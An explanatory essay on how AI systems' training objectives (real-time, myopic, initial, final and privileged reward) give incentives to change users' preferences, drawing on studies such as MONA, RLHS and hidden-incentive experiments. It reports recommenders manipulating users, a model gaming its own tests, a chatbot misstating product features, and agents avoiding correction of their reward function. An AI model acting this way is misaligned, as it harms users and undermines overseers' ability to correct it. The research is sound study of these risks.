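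### The defender's reply and strategic voting

A committed defender of real-time reward can grant that a common scale is needed and suppose we have one. If the scores are correct and comparable, Bob does get more out of ten steps as a conspiracy theorist than out of ten quiet ones. If we are still appalled, perhaps we don't believe the scores. We may think natural Bob would object far more strongly than a score of −100 reflects, and more strongly the longer the change would last. In that case his score for the first showing should fall as the horizon grows, and an agent maximizing real-time reward would leave him alone.

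Carroll and colleagues answer that this amounts to letting natural Bob vote strategically, by misreporting his preferences to change the result. Over a horizon of ten, never showing the content earns 100 and the nine later showings earn 900, so natural Bob has to score the first showing below −800 to prevent the influence. If he scores it at −1,000, influenced Bob can raise his own score for each showing from 100 to 125. Always showing the content then earns 125, again more than 100. Natural Bob then lowers his score further, influenced Bob raises his, and the scores never settle.

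The defender might reply that natural Bob isn't exaggerating, because becoming a conspiracy theorist for forty years is worse than becoming one for an afternoon, and an honest score would reflect that. This is probably right about natural Bob, but it abandons the idea behind real-time reward, that each self judges only its own time. His score for one step would now include his judgment of forty years that a different self will live through. A defender who still wants each self to judge only its own time has to accept Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist, at least with a shared scale and Bob's original numbers.

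### Myopic reward

Influencing Bob increases the system's reward only because of what he will think later. An obvious remedy is to stop the system from taking later rewards into account. Myopic reward does this by setting the horizon to one step, so the system maximises only R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) at each step.

A myopic system has no incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it does have an incentive to keep him one if he already is. It doesn't show natural Bob the content, because a reward of 10 is more than −100. If Bob starts out influenced, it shows him the content at every step, because 100 is more than −100, and this prevents the recovery he would have made without it.

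The remedy has nevertheless been popular. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that most recommender systems in use still chose content myopically, and that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings optimised only the next reply. Researchers had disagreed about whether this was safe. Some recommended short horizons as a protection against influence, while others gave examples of influence that increases reward within a single step. YouTube engineers had tried longer horizons to remove a harmful kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing several ways the horizon matters.

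The horizon limits what the system can learn to do. If it takes twenty steps to teach someone a difficult idea or to wear down their resistance to one, the result falls outside the horizon of a system that trains over five steps. Shortening the horizon therefore rules out slower kinds of influence, along with much of the useful long-term help.

Some influence is possible over a short horizon but doesn't increase total reward, because the system gives up reward while changing the person and needs enough remaining steps to make up the loss. For example, the system can change Bob in one step, but the total is higher only from the third step.

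With other kinds of influence, the benefit comes first and the harm later, so a longer horizon helps. Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose a trusting user scores an ordinary article at 5 and a clickbait article at 8, but after one clickbait article becomes disillusioned and scores everything at 1. A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait immediately and collects 17 points over ten steps, while ordinary articles alone would have collected 50.

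The best plan over exactly ten steps is nine ordinary articles followed by one piece of clickbait, for 53 points. If the interaction ends after ten steps, the user sees the clickbait at the end. If the system instead makes a new plan after every article and always looks at least two steps ahead, it never reaches the last step of a plan and keeps showing ordinary articles.

So changing the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. Carroll and colleagues imagine developers lengthening a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait, after which the recommender learns to make people addicted. They leave open how often real recommenders learn such strategies.

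### Influence that is best only at medium horizons

Even for a single kind of influence, whether influencing the person is optimal can change more than once as the horizon lengthens. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system chooses at the start whether to do nothing throughout or influence the person throughout. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, while the person is still in their original state. The changed person then gives it 9 points, and the score falls by 1 at each later step, eventually going below zero.

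| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 25 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The influence is best at every horizon from 6 to 15 and at no others. A developer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no influence at either and might wrongly conclude that a horizon of 10 was safe.

Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the better choice keeps switching as the horizon grows. If the system influences the person, every step earns 1. If it doesn't, the first step earns some small positive amount below 1, and later steps earn 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influencing the person therefore earns more in total at every odd horizon and less at every even one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the changed state to have a higher long-run average, because here both averages are 1. They expect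 such switching to be very rare in practice, and it is hard to think of a realistic example. The medium-horizon case is more plausible, since a fad that takes some effort to start and eventually bores people would look much like it.

### How retraining can undo myopia

A system can also look far ahead even if nobody set a long horizon. Many recommenders choose one item at a time, picking the one with the highest predicted long-term result, such as how much longer the user will watch in that session. YouTube worked this way in 2016, according to Carroll and colleagues. The developers deploy the system, record what happens, retrain the prediction model on the new data, and deploy the system again.

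Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs. Retraining the model estimates how well the current policy does in the long run from each situation, and choosing the item with the highest prediction then improves the policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating these two steps leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the period the long-term metric covers.

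We can see how this happens from Bob's numbers. Suppose that sessions last three steps, that the first system never shows conspiracy content except in a few random trials, and that the predictions take Bob's cognitive state into account. In these trials, a natural Bob who sees the content at the first step sees no more of it afterwards. His session scores −100, −100 and 10, a total of −190, compared with 30 for a session without the content. The retrained system therefore doesn't show the content to natural Bobs. But once Bob is influenced, showing him more of it gives a better total in the trials than stopping, so the retrained system keeps showing it to influenced Bobs.

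This changes the data for the next round. A natural Bob who sees the content at the first step, in another random trial, now keeps seeing it, and his session scores −100, 100 and 100. That total of 100 is higher than 30, so after the second retraining the system shows the content to natural Bobs at the start of the session. The system only ever chose the item with the best prediction and never planned a sequence of actions, but its predictions came to include the effects of its own later choices.

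In real systems, long-term predictions are often poor, users and content change between rounds, and most recommenders filter and reorder their choices for variety. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect. But to establish that a system is myopic, a developer needs to check what the metric covers and how the system is retrained, as well as whether it picks one item at a time.

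### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already found experimentally that myopia is hard to guarantee. They studied algorithms that improve their results by changing the people or data they deal with. They call an incentive to do so "hidden" if the learning algorithm behaves as though it weren't there. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal the incentive, even when the reward stayed the same.

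One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses one point at the next step. An agent that maximizes only the present reward should therefore defect, although constant defection earns −½ per step and constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperating in this test represents investing in a change that pays off later, so a supposedly myopic agent that learns to cooperate has failed, even though cooperation is usually desirable.

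Simple myopic learners nearly always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners together and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate. Each was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate were earning more when the learners were compared, so the procedure kept copying them.

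A second failure occurred without a population of agents. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore all future reward, yet in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last move usually gets 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the time before, and −½ when it defects, because it also defected the time before. Cooperation therefore looks about as good as defection or better. A recommender that can't observe Bob's cognitive state could make the same mistake. If it usually shows conspiracy content, most of the Bobs who see that content are already influenced, so it appears to be popular.

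Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At the same level of accuracy, it produced more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. The simulation was designed so that these changes would always occur, so the result shows only that the training method can increase them.

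One attempted solution was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier investment. This worked well in the simple tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in the more realistic news simulation.

Myopia still has some value despite their results, since the simplest learners did behave myopically. Krueger and colleagues also mention the advantage that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences needn't have an incentive to preserve them either, so people remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

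### Myopia with far-sighted approval

The most obvious cost of myopia is that a system that ignores the future isn't much use for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get some of the foresight back. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system still maximises only the reward for its present action, but that reward now has two parts:

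r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first part is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can therefore learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues use the causal notion of an instrumental control incentive to prove that MONA limits what a system has an incentive to control. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a system choosing an action has an incentive to control the present state and reward and all later ones. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the present state, the present reward and the overseer's approval, so it gains nothing by setting up a situation that will bring easy reward later.

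In one experiment with MONA, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. It was rewarded for tests that were valid and correct, even if they checked very little. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so code could pass just by returning that answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was much better. This pattern appeared across ten runs of each method.

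This is good evidence that the method can stop a system from corrupting its own later evaluation. It is less direct evidence about changing people, because the programming task has a correct answer that stays fixed while the model games the tests. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA can't prevent undesirable behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. They note that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. A system trained this way may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Because the risks from today's systems are limited, they didn't recommend using MONA on them, and presented it as preparation for far more capable ones.

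The rule against using observed outcomes also separates MONA from the retrained recommender. Both choose one action at a time, using an estimate of its long-term value. The recommender's estimate comes from what happened to earlier users, so the recommender picks up strategies that no person proposed or understood. Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that making approval depend on outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking, even though the optimisation is still myopic.

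In Bob's case, MONA's result depends on how the overseer values his future. Suppose the horizon is three, and the overseer expects influenced Bob to enjoy the content and counts that enjoyment in full. Showing the content at the first step gets an immediate reward of −100 and an approval of 200 for the two later steps. Doing nothing gets 10 and an approval of 20. The system therefore shows Bob the content, as it would under real-time reward with the same horizon. If the overseer instead judged the later steps by natural Bob's preferences, showing the content would get an approval of −200, and the system would do nothing.

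## Judging everything by the first or the last preferences

In the MONA example, the system left Bob alone once the overseer judged the later steps by natural Bob's preferences. Initial reward makes this a general rule and scores every step with the reward function the person has at the start:

U_IR(ξ) = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

If Bob starts out natural, the system never shows him the content, however long the horizon is. Influenced Bob's enjoyment isn't counted, so it can't make up for the early loss as it did under real-time reward. The designer also doesn't need to put the two selves' scores on a common scale, because only one self's scores are used.

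The final reward objective instead scores every step with the reward function the person has at the end. There are reasonable arguments for both objectives, but each can lead a system to change people or to stop them changing.

### Binding a later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He wants her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self.

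If he does ask, twenty years later, many people would feel that the promise is still somewhat binding. An assistant that maximised initial reward would keep the promise.

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) uses the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens even though their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Alice makes the same kind of request when she asks her assistant to refuse to order her junk food.

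Ulysses is an easier case than the nobleman because his change of mind is brief. He objects to the ropes only while the ship is passing the Sirens and is glad of them afterwards, so his first and last preferences agree. The nobleman may never return to his old ideals, so keeping the promise means putting preferences he no longer holds above the ones he has now.

Parfit also distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that aren't. Someone who plans to swim this afternoon usually wants to swim only if she still feels like it then, whereas the nobleman wants the land given away whatever he later thinks. Initial reward treats both desires as unconditional. A reward function in a DR-MDP depends on the state, the action and the next state, but not on the person's cognitive state at that step. Unless the designer records the swimmer's later wishes in the state,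 the system will send her swimming when she no longer wants to go.

The other argument for initial reward is safety. If later preferences don't affect the score, the system seems to have no reason to change them.

### Planning with the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse a closely related method, current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent scores each future step by the reward function that will be in force at that step, so it can gain by altering that function. An agent using the proposed method does the following instead:

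1. It takes the reward function in force now.
2. It simulates the futures that its possible actions would lead to.
3. It scores every state in those futures with the present reward function, even states that come after a change of reward function.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan.
5. At the next step it starts again, with whatever reward function is then in force.

In symbols, the agent at time k maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the reward function at time t and both sums cover the steps after k.

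Because of the last item in the list, the agent can undo its own work. Suppose that in the world of rocks and diamonds, the reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the designers correct it. The agent first pushes rocks into the goal area, then pushes them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent, and they distinguish two kinds of agent by whether the simulation takes this inconsistency into account.

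A "TI-considering" agent assumes that its later actions will follow its later reward functions. It therefore predicts that after a correction it will remove the rocks, which is a loss under its present reward function. In the grid world, the designers' correction takes effect when the agent crosses a tile that represents the user, so this agent goes around that tile. It also avoids the tiles that flip the weights, to keep the weights as they are.

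A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it will keep its current reward function whatever happens. A correction makes no difference to the futures it simulates, so it neither avoids the user nor changes the weights. If the user's tile is in its path, the agent walks over it and starts collecting diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Developers may also get one kind of agent without choosing it. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, which assumes the best possible action at every later step, may produce TI-ignoring agents. Some versions of SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce TI-considering ones.

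The safety argument for initial reward is strongest for TI-ignoring agents. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided that two assumptions hold:

- The reward function is private, so it has no direct effect on the state of the world.
- The reward function is state-based, so a state's score doesn't depend on which reward function is in force at the time.

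If we add a third assumption, that changes in the reward function reveal nothing about how the world works, then the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it.

These assumptions are plausible for a reward function stored as a computer program, but much less so for a person's preferences, which constantly affect what the person does. A nobleman who cares about remaining a socialist, and not just about the land, also violates the second assumption, because he judges the future partly by what he will want in it. An assistant serving him would have a reason to keep him a socialist.

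Another drawback, which Everitt and colleagues mention, is that an agent that optimizes only its current objective may leave itself unable to achieve the next one. For example, if a young man sees no point in saving, an assistant could help him spend everything he earns, and it would then have no savings to work with when he began to worry about retirement.

### Strotz's planners

Economists had described the same two kinds of planner much earlier. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Robert Strotz studied people who give extra weight to the present and therefore abandon plans that seemed best when they made them.

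Suppose a man has a bottle of wine that improves with age, and he halves the value of anything that isn't happening this year.

| Year he drinks it | Value when he drinks it | Value as seen in year 1 | Value as seen in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

In year 1 he most wants to wait and drink the bottle in year 3. If he doesn't foresee that he will change his mind, he keeps the bottle and drinks it in year 2. By his year-1 values, this is the worst of the three outcomes.

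If he does foresee it, he knows that keeping the bottle means drinking it in year 2, which is worth 7.5 to him. Drinking it immediately is worth 10, so he does that. He could do better by giving the bottle to a friend who promises not to return it before year 3, which is worth 12 to him. Strotz discussed both responses: choosing the best plan that one will actually follow, and committing in advance.

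Later economists called the two planners naive and sophisticated. The TI-ignoring agent plans like the naive man, and the TI-considering agent like the sophisticated one, who has a motive to find a friend who can lock up his wine. But for an AI assistant, preserving the reward function would mean preserving its user's preferences. The man with the wine, Ulysses and the nobleman all chose to bind themselves and chose what to bind themselves to, while a user whose assistant quietly prevents a change of mind has made neither choice.

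### Keeping people as they are

If Bob starts out influenced, a system that maximises initial reward shows him conspiracy content at every step. Over ten steps this scores 1,000, while leaving him alone scores −1,000. He would have recovered after one step without the system. Even if some chance event moved him to the natural state, the system would keep showing him the content despite his new objection.

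Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting the term from "value lock-in", the idea that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society. In reward lock-in, a system unnaturally keeps one person at a particular reward function.

The "initial" preferences may be the ones a person happened to have when the developers collected data. Reward modelling can be interpreted this way, since developers first learn a reward function from people's feedback and then train a system to maximise it over a long interaction. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way on the preferences of a patient named Charlie. If he approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

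Updating the reward function regularly doesn't always help. For example, when influenced Bob is asked again after a month of conspiracy content, he gives the same answers as before.

Updating the reward function can even cause lock-in. Suppose Bob starts out natural and a friend then persuades him that the theories are true. A system that still used his original reward function would show him nothing, and he would recover. A system that replanned at each step with his current reward function would start showing him the content because he now likes it, and this would prevent his recovery. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of replanning as essentially the TI-ignoring method.

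Lock-in can also happen because someone never gets to try an alternative. In Carroll and colleagues' version of *Overcooked*, a player can start out liking only plates. The player wanders into a corner of the kitchen that has only onions and decides to carry one back, since it takes almost no effort and helps the score. The robot has an incentive to stop the player from doing this.

To see why, let θ be the player's liking for onions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1 − θ the liking for plates. Each onion the player delivers moves θ halfway to 1, so one onion takes it from 0 to ½. A dish needs three onions and one plate, so handling the onions now brings 1.5 points of enjoyment per dish, while handling the plate brings only 0.5. The player will probably want to switch from plates to onions.

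Under the initial reward function, a dish is worth 26 points if the player brings the plate and 25 if the robot does. Blocking the onion loses at most a third of a dish, or about 8 points, and saves 1 point on every later dish. If the pair would make the same number of later dishes either way, blocking is worthwhile once there are nine or more. The player never finds out that onions are fun, but this isn't a loss by the preferences they started with.

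The nobleman does ask for lock-in, but only for one ideal that he considers essential to himself. Initial reward equally protects every preference a person has at the start, including a taste for plates that the player has never had reason to question.

### Satisfying a preference by changing the person

Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Parfit describes a man who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it, and who no longer wants it when he is older. Carroll and colleagues adapt this into a case about an AI assistant and its user, Derek, who very much wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but does nothing about it. The assistant can motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

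Carroll and colleagues put Derek's unhappiness at −10 per step, and we choose simple numbers for the rest. Ambitious Derek gives a reward of 10 to each step he spends as a poet, unhappy Derek gives −10, and both give 0 to any other step. If the assistant encourages him, he is an unhappy poet at the next step; otherwise, he is ambitious and not a poet.

| Over ten steps | Never encourage | Always encourage |
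|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 0 | 90 |
| Real-time reward | 0 | −90 |

To maximize initial reward, the assistant therefore makes him a poet and keeps him one. If we change unhappy Derek's score to −1,000, his real-time reward falls to −9,000, but the recommendation stays the same, and it would do so however miserable the later self was.

Replanning at each step doesn't solve the problem. The assistant encourages ambitious Derek, finds at the next step that he hates poetry, and stops. His ambition then returns, and the assistant encourages him again. Derek is a poet at every second step and hates it each time.

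Derek's case is easier to defend than Bob's, because Derek wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness. Some people knowingly choose difficult vocations, and it isn't obvious that an assistant should stop them. Carroll and colleagues grant that real-time reward is a flawed standard, but still find it undesirable for a system to lead someone into constant dissatisfaction for the sake of a goal they have given up. Either way, the example shows that a system which ignores later preferences may still influence them.

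Derek's change of preference is a side effect, since the assistant would get the same score if he enjoyed being a poet. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the assistant raises its score by changing a man's preferences. The man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the assistant frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted. This scores 0 under his original reward function, up from −1, but −5 under his new one, because he now misses a higher target and worries about it.

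The water example also violates Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the reward function is private. The man's target affects how much he drinks, so changing the target is useful even to a system that judges only by the old one. Exceptions like this are easy to find, because teachers, coaches and advertisers routinely influence behaviour by changing what people want.

### Judging from the end

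Suppose a woman hates the exercises her physiotherapist sets after an operation. A year later she can walk without pain and is glad he insisted. If we want to know whether he treated her well, it seems sensible to ask her now. She knows how things turned out, and she may have become a better judge of what matters to her.

Final reward applies this to everything:

U_FR(ξ) = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1,

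where θ_H is the person's cognitive state after the last step.

Showing Bob the conspiracy content is optimal under this objective even with a horizon of one step, because he scores the step at 100 if he ends it influenced and at only 10 if he ends it natural. Natural Bob's score of −100 is left out because the objective uses only the preferences Bob has at the end, and by then he has been influenced.

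Under real-time reward, the first showing caused a loss that later showings had to make up. Under final reward there is no such loss, so showing Bob the content would be best at every horizon even if influenced Bob scored each showing at only 11, compared with the 10 that natural Bob gives each step without it.

Under final reward, the system's actions affect which self evaluates them. Each course of action leads to a particular final self, and the objective favours the course whose final self gives it the highest total. Unlike initial reward, final reward compares scores from different selves, so it needs a common scale. It also favours courses of action that lead to selves who give high scores readily.

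This is clearest in the earlier case where both selves scored influence 5 points below doing nothing, but the changed self scored everything 20 points higher. Over three steps, the best plan for final reward is to do nothing twice and then influence the person in the last step. The changed self scores the three steps 25, 25 and 20, for a total of 70. Never influencing the person totals only 15, because the original self does the scoring, even though both selves prefer that plan.

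The result is no better for Derek. Over ten steps, the assistant encourages him at the first nine and stops at the tenth, so his old ambition has returned when the steps are judged. He then gives a score of 90 to the nine steps he spent as a poet, even though he hated them at the time.

The verdict also depends on when the designer chooses to end the interaction. Ulysses approves of the ropes if it ends after the ship has passed the Sirens, but not if it ends during their song.

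Despite all this, hindsight does help in some cases. In the earlier clickbait example, a trusting user scores ordinary articles at 5 and clickbait at 8, and a disillusioned one scores everything at 1. Over ten articles, the totals are:

| | Ordinary articles only | Nine ordinary, then clickbait | Clickbait only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 50 | 53 | 80 |
| Real-time reward | 50 | 53 | 17 |
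| Final reward | 50 | 10 | 10 |

A system that maximizes initial reward recommends only clickbait, because it scores every recommendation as the trusting user would, even after the user has lost that trust. With real-time reward, as before, the system saves one piece of clickbait for the end. Only final reward leads it to avoid clickbait altogether, since a disillusioned user would mark down the whole experience.

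Final reward works here because the person judges harshly after the harmful influence, whereas the influence in Bob's case produces enthusiasm. The argument from hindsight depends on people's later evaluations being better than their earlier ones, but the objective includes no test of what changed them.

### Ratings given after a reply or a conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train chatbots on human ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that standard RLHF for language models can be seen as similar to final reward.

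The match is close only if the rater evaluates everything that came before from their cognitive state at the end. It also depends on the same idealisations as the match between recommenders and real-time reward. Under these conditions, training teaches the system both which final state to bring about in the rater and which outputs a rater in that state will favour.

If training optimizes only the chatbot's next reply, each reply is a complete interaction with a horizon of one step. This is why Carroll and colleagues can list RLHF under myopic reward too. The reader still judges the reply after reading it, and Bob's case shows that one step can be enough to change the reader's preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery, an authoritative tone and hidden information can be ways to win over the rater, and that this may partly explain sycophancy.

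Often the rater is a paid annotator reading someone else's conversation. Training then creates an incentive to influence the annotator, who may not resemble the eventual user. Some tactics might work on both, but Carroll and colleagues leave open how far this happens in general.

### Adding hindsight to the feedback

A rater who has just finished a conversation doesn't yet know where the advice will lead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gives a chatbot an incentive to make people too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating. The simulation can leave out what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by lying about it.

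The main test was a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the full details of three products, and a customer had to ask it about them. The customer's "true utility" was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed a stated requirement. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A large language model played the customer and supplied the ratings for training.

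Liang and colleagues trained the small open model Llama-2-7b on two versions of this feedback. When it was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. When it was trained with partial hindsight, which revealed some of the outcome, its average rating was only 0.41, but its true utility rose to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately.

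In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three products had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

They then tested two chatbots, both based on the newer Llama-3-8b, on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and gave a rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

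| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots right after talking to them, so immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest one. This is strong evidence that a little hindsight can remove an incentive to mislead, at least for simple purchases with a clear requirement. Participants chose from set questions and received prepared answers, so the study doesn't test how the chatbots would do in free conversation.

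The experiment addresses missing and distorted information, but not altered preferences. In Liang and colleagues' model, a fixed parameter represents what the person wants, and the conversation can change only the person's beliefs and other internal states. The experiment also gave participants fixed requirements, so a person told to find an 8K television could be wrong about whether a product had 8K, but had little opportunity to decide that 8K didn't matter.

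Their mathematical argument relies on the same assumption. If the person discounts each later step by a factor γ, and rewards lie between a lowest and a highest value, then seeing N further steps leaves an error in comparing two options of at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and under 0.05 for N = 50. The rating approaches the person's true utility as they see more of the outcome, because a single reward function defines that utility throughout.

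Bob has no such reward function. If the system shows him ten more steps of conspiracy content before asking for a rating, he has more information about his life as a conspiracy theorist and is even more pleased with it. Similarly, a shopper whom a chatbot had talked out of wanting 8K would be satisfied when the product arrived without it. Simulating the outcome without the chatbot's claims doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator still takes part in the conversation and may want something different afterward.

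For the woman with the physiotherapist, hindsight simulation could show that the exercises work, but not whether her later values are better than her earlier ones.

### The same choice in policy on nudging

Governments also influence what people choose, and sometimes what they want. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" for a change in how options are presented, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. They proposed that nudges should make people better off, as judged by the people themselves.

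In *As Judged By Themselves* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein consider how this test applies when a policy changes the preferences people use to judge it. Paul is known for her work on transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which can change what people care about in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. When a nudge leads to such a change, the test can give different answers depending on whether people judge before or after it.

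Suppose a city has to choose a green or a standard electricity tariff as the default, and people tend to grow attached to the tariff they have. Beforehand, 40 per cent of residents favour the green tariff. After a year on either tariff, 70 per cent would favour the one they had. If the city goes by majority opinion after the year, it can justify either default. If it goes by majority opinion beforehand, it has to choose the standard tariff, even though most residents would have come to prefer the green one.

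## Choosing one authoritative reward function

The city could also stop counting votes and ask what residents would want if they fully understood both tariffs. If that question has one answer, it doesn't matter whether the city asks it before or after the year. Privileged reward works in a similar way. The designer treats one reward function as authoritative, writes its cognitive state as θ*, and scores every step with it:

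U_PR(ξ) = Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

If the designer picks natural Bob's reward function, the system never shows Bob conspiracy content, even if he starts out influenced, so he recovers after one step. Optimizing the reward function he started with would have kept him influenced. Since only one reward function is in use, the designer doesn't have to compare natural Bob's rewards with influenced Bob's.

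This approach works only if the designer picks the right θ*. If the designer picks influenced Bob's reward function instead, the system shows him the content at every step. A designer can stipulate θ*, try to work out what an idealised version of the person would want, or try to infer a preference the person had all along.

### Stipulating the right preferences

A hospital could treat a delirious patient's lucid preferences as authoritative. Hardly anyone would object, because delirium is a recognised impairment and the patient himself agrees whenever he is lucid.

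Stipulating θ* is harder to justify when the task is broad. A general assistant may help the same person with diet, money, politics and grief, and there may be no single state of mind that is best for judging all of these. Someone in mourning might see clearly what matters in their family and still make bad decisions about their savings. A company that stipulated θ* for every subject would be deciding how its users ought to live. Carroll and colleagues list this need for a normative choice as a weakness of privileged reward.

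### Asking an idealised self

Philosophers have tried to describe whose judgement should count without deciding each case themselves. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analysed claims about right and wrong as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows and can vividly imagine all the non-moral facts, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

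Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that they would want the same things. In one of his examples, a person must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. They ask for box A because they think the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so there is a clear sense in which they want box B.

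Bob may be in the same position. If influenced Bob likes the content only because he falsely believes it is true, a Bob who knew the facts wouldn't want it. Firth's observer is a less natural choice of θ* for him, because complete impartiality would remove the attachments that make his preferences his own. An ideal Bob should know the facts and keep his tastes, but someone has to decide which of his attitudes are tastes and which are mistakes.

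No one can ask the ideal Bob, either. Carroll and colleagues assume that each cognitive state in a DR-MDP can be reached under some policy. But no policy could make Bob perfectly informed, so the designer has to add R_θ* from outside, using a model of how Bob's views would change if he learned more. Two reasonable models could produce different ideal Bobs, for example if he learns the same facts in a different order in each.

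What an ideal self wants for itself may also be useless to the real person. A pupil who already understood all of mathematics wouldn't want a maths lesson. The designer has to ask what the ideal pupil would want for the actual one, and the answer depends on what the actual pupil knows. So, as with the swimmer's later wishes, the state has to include every fact about the real person that would matter to the ideal one.

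### Inferring a preference that never changed

Some researchers avoid idealisation by treating a person's reward function as fixed but hidden. On this view, people's choices usually change because their beliefs about what satisfies them change, not because they want different things.

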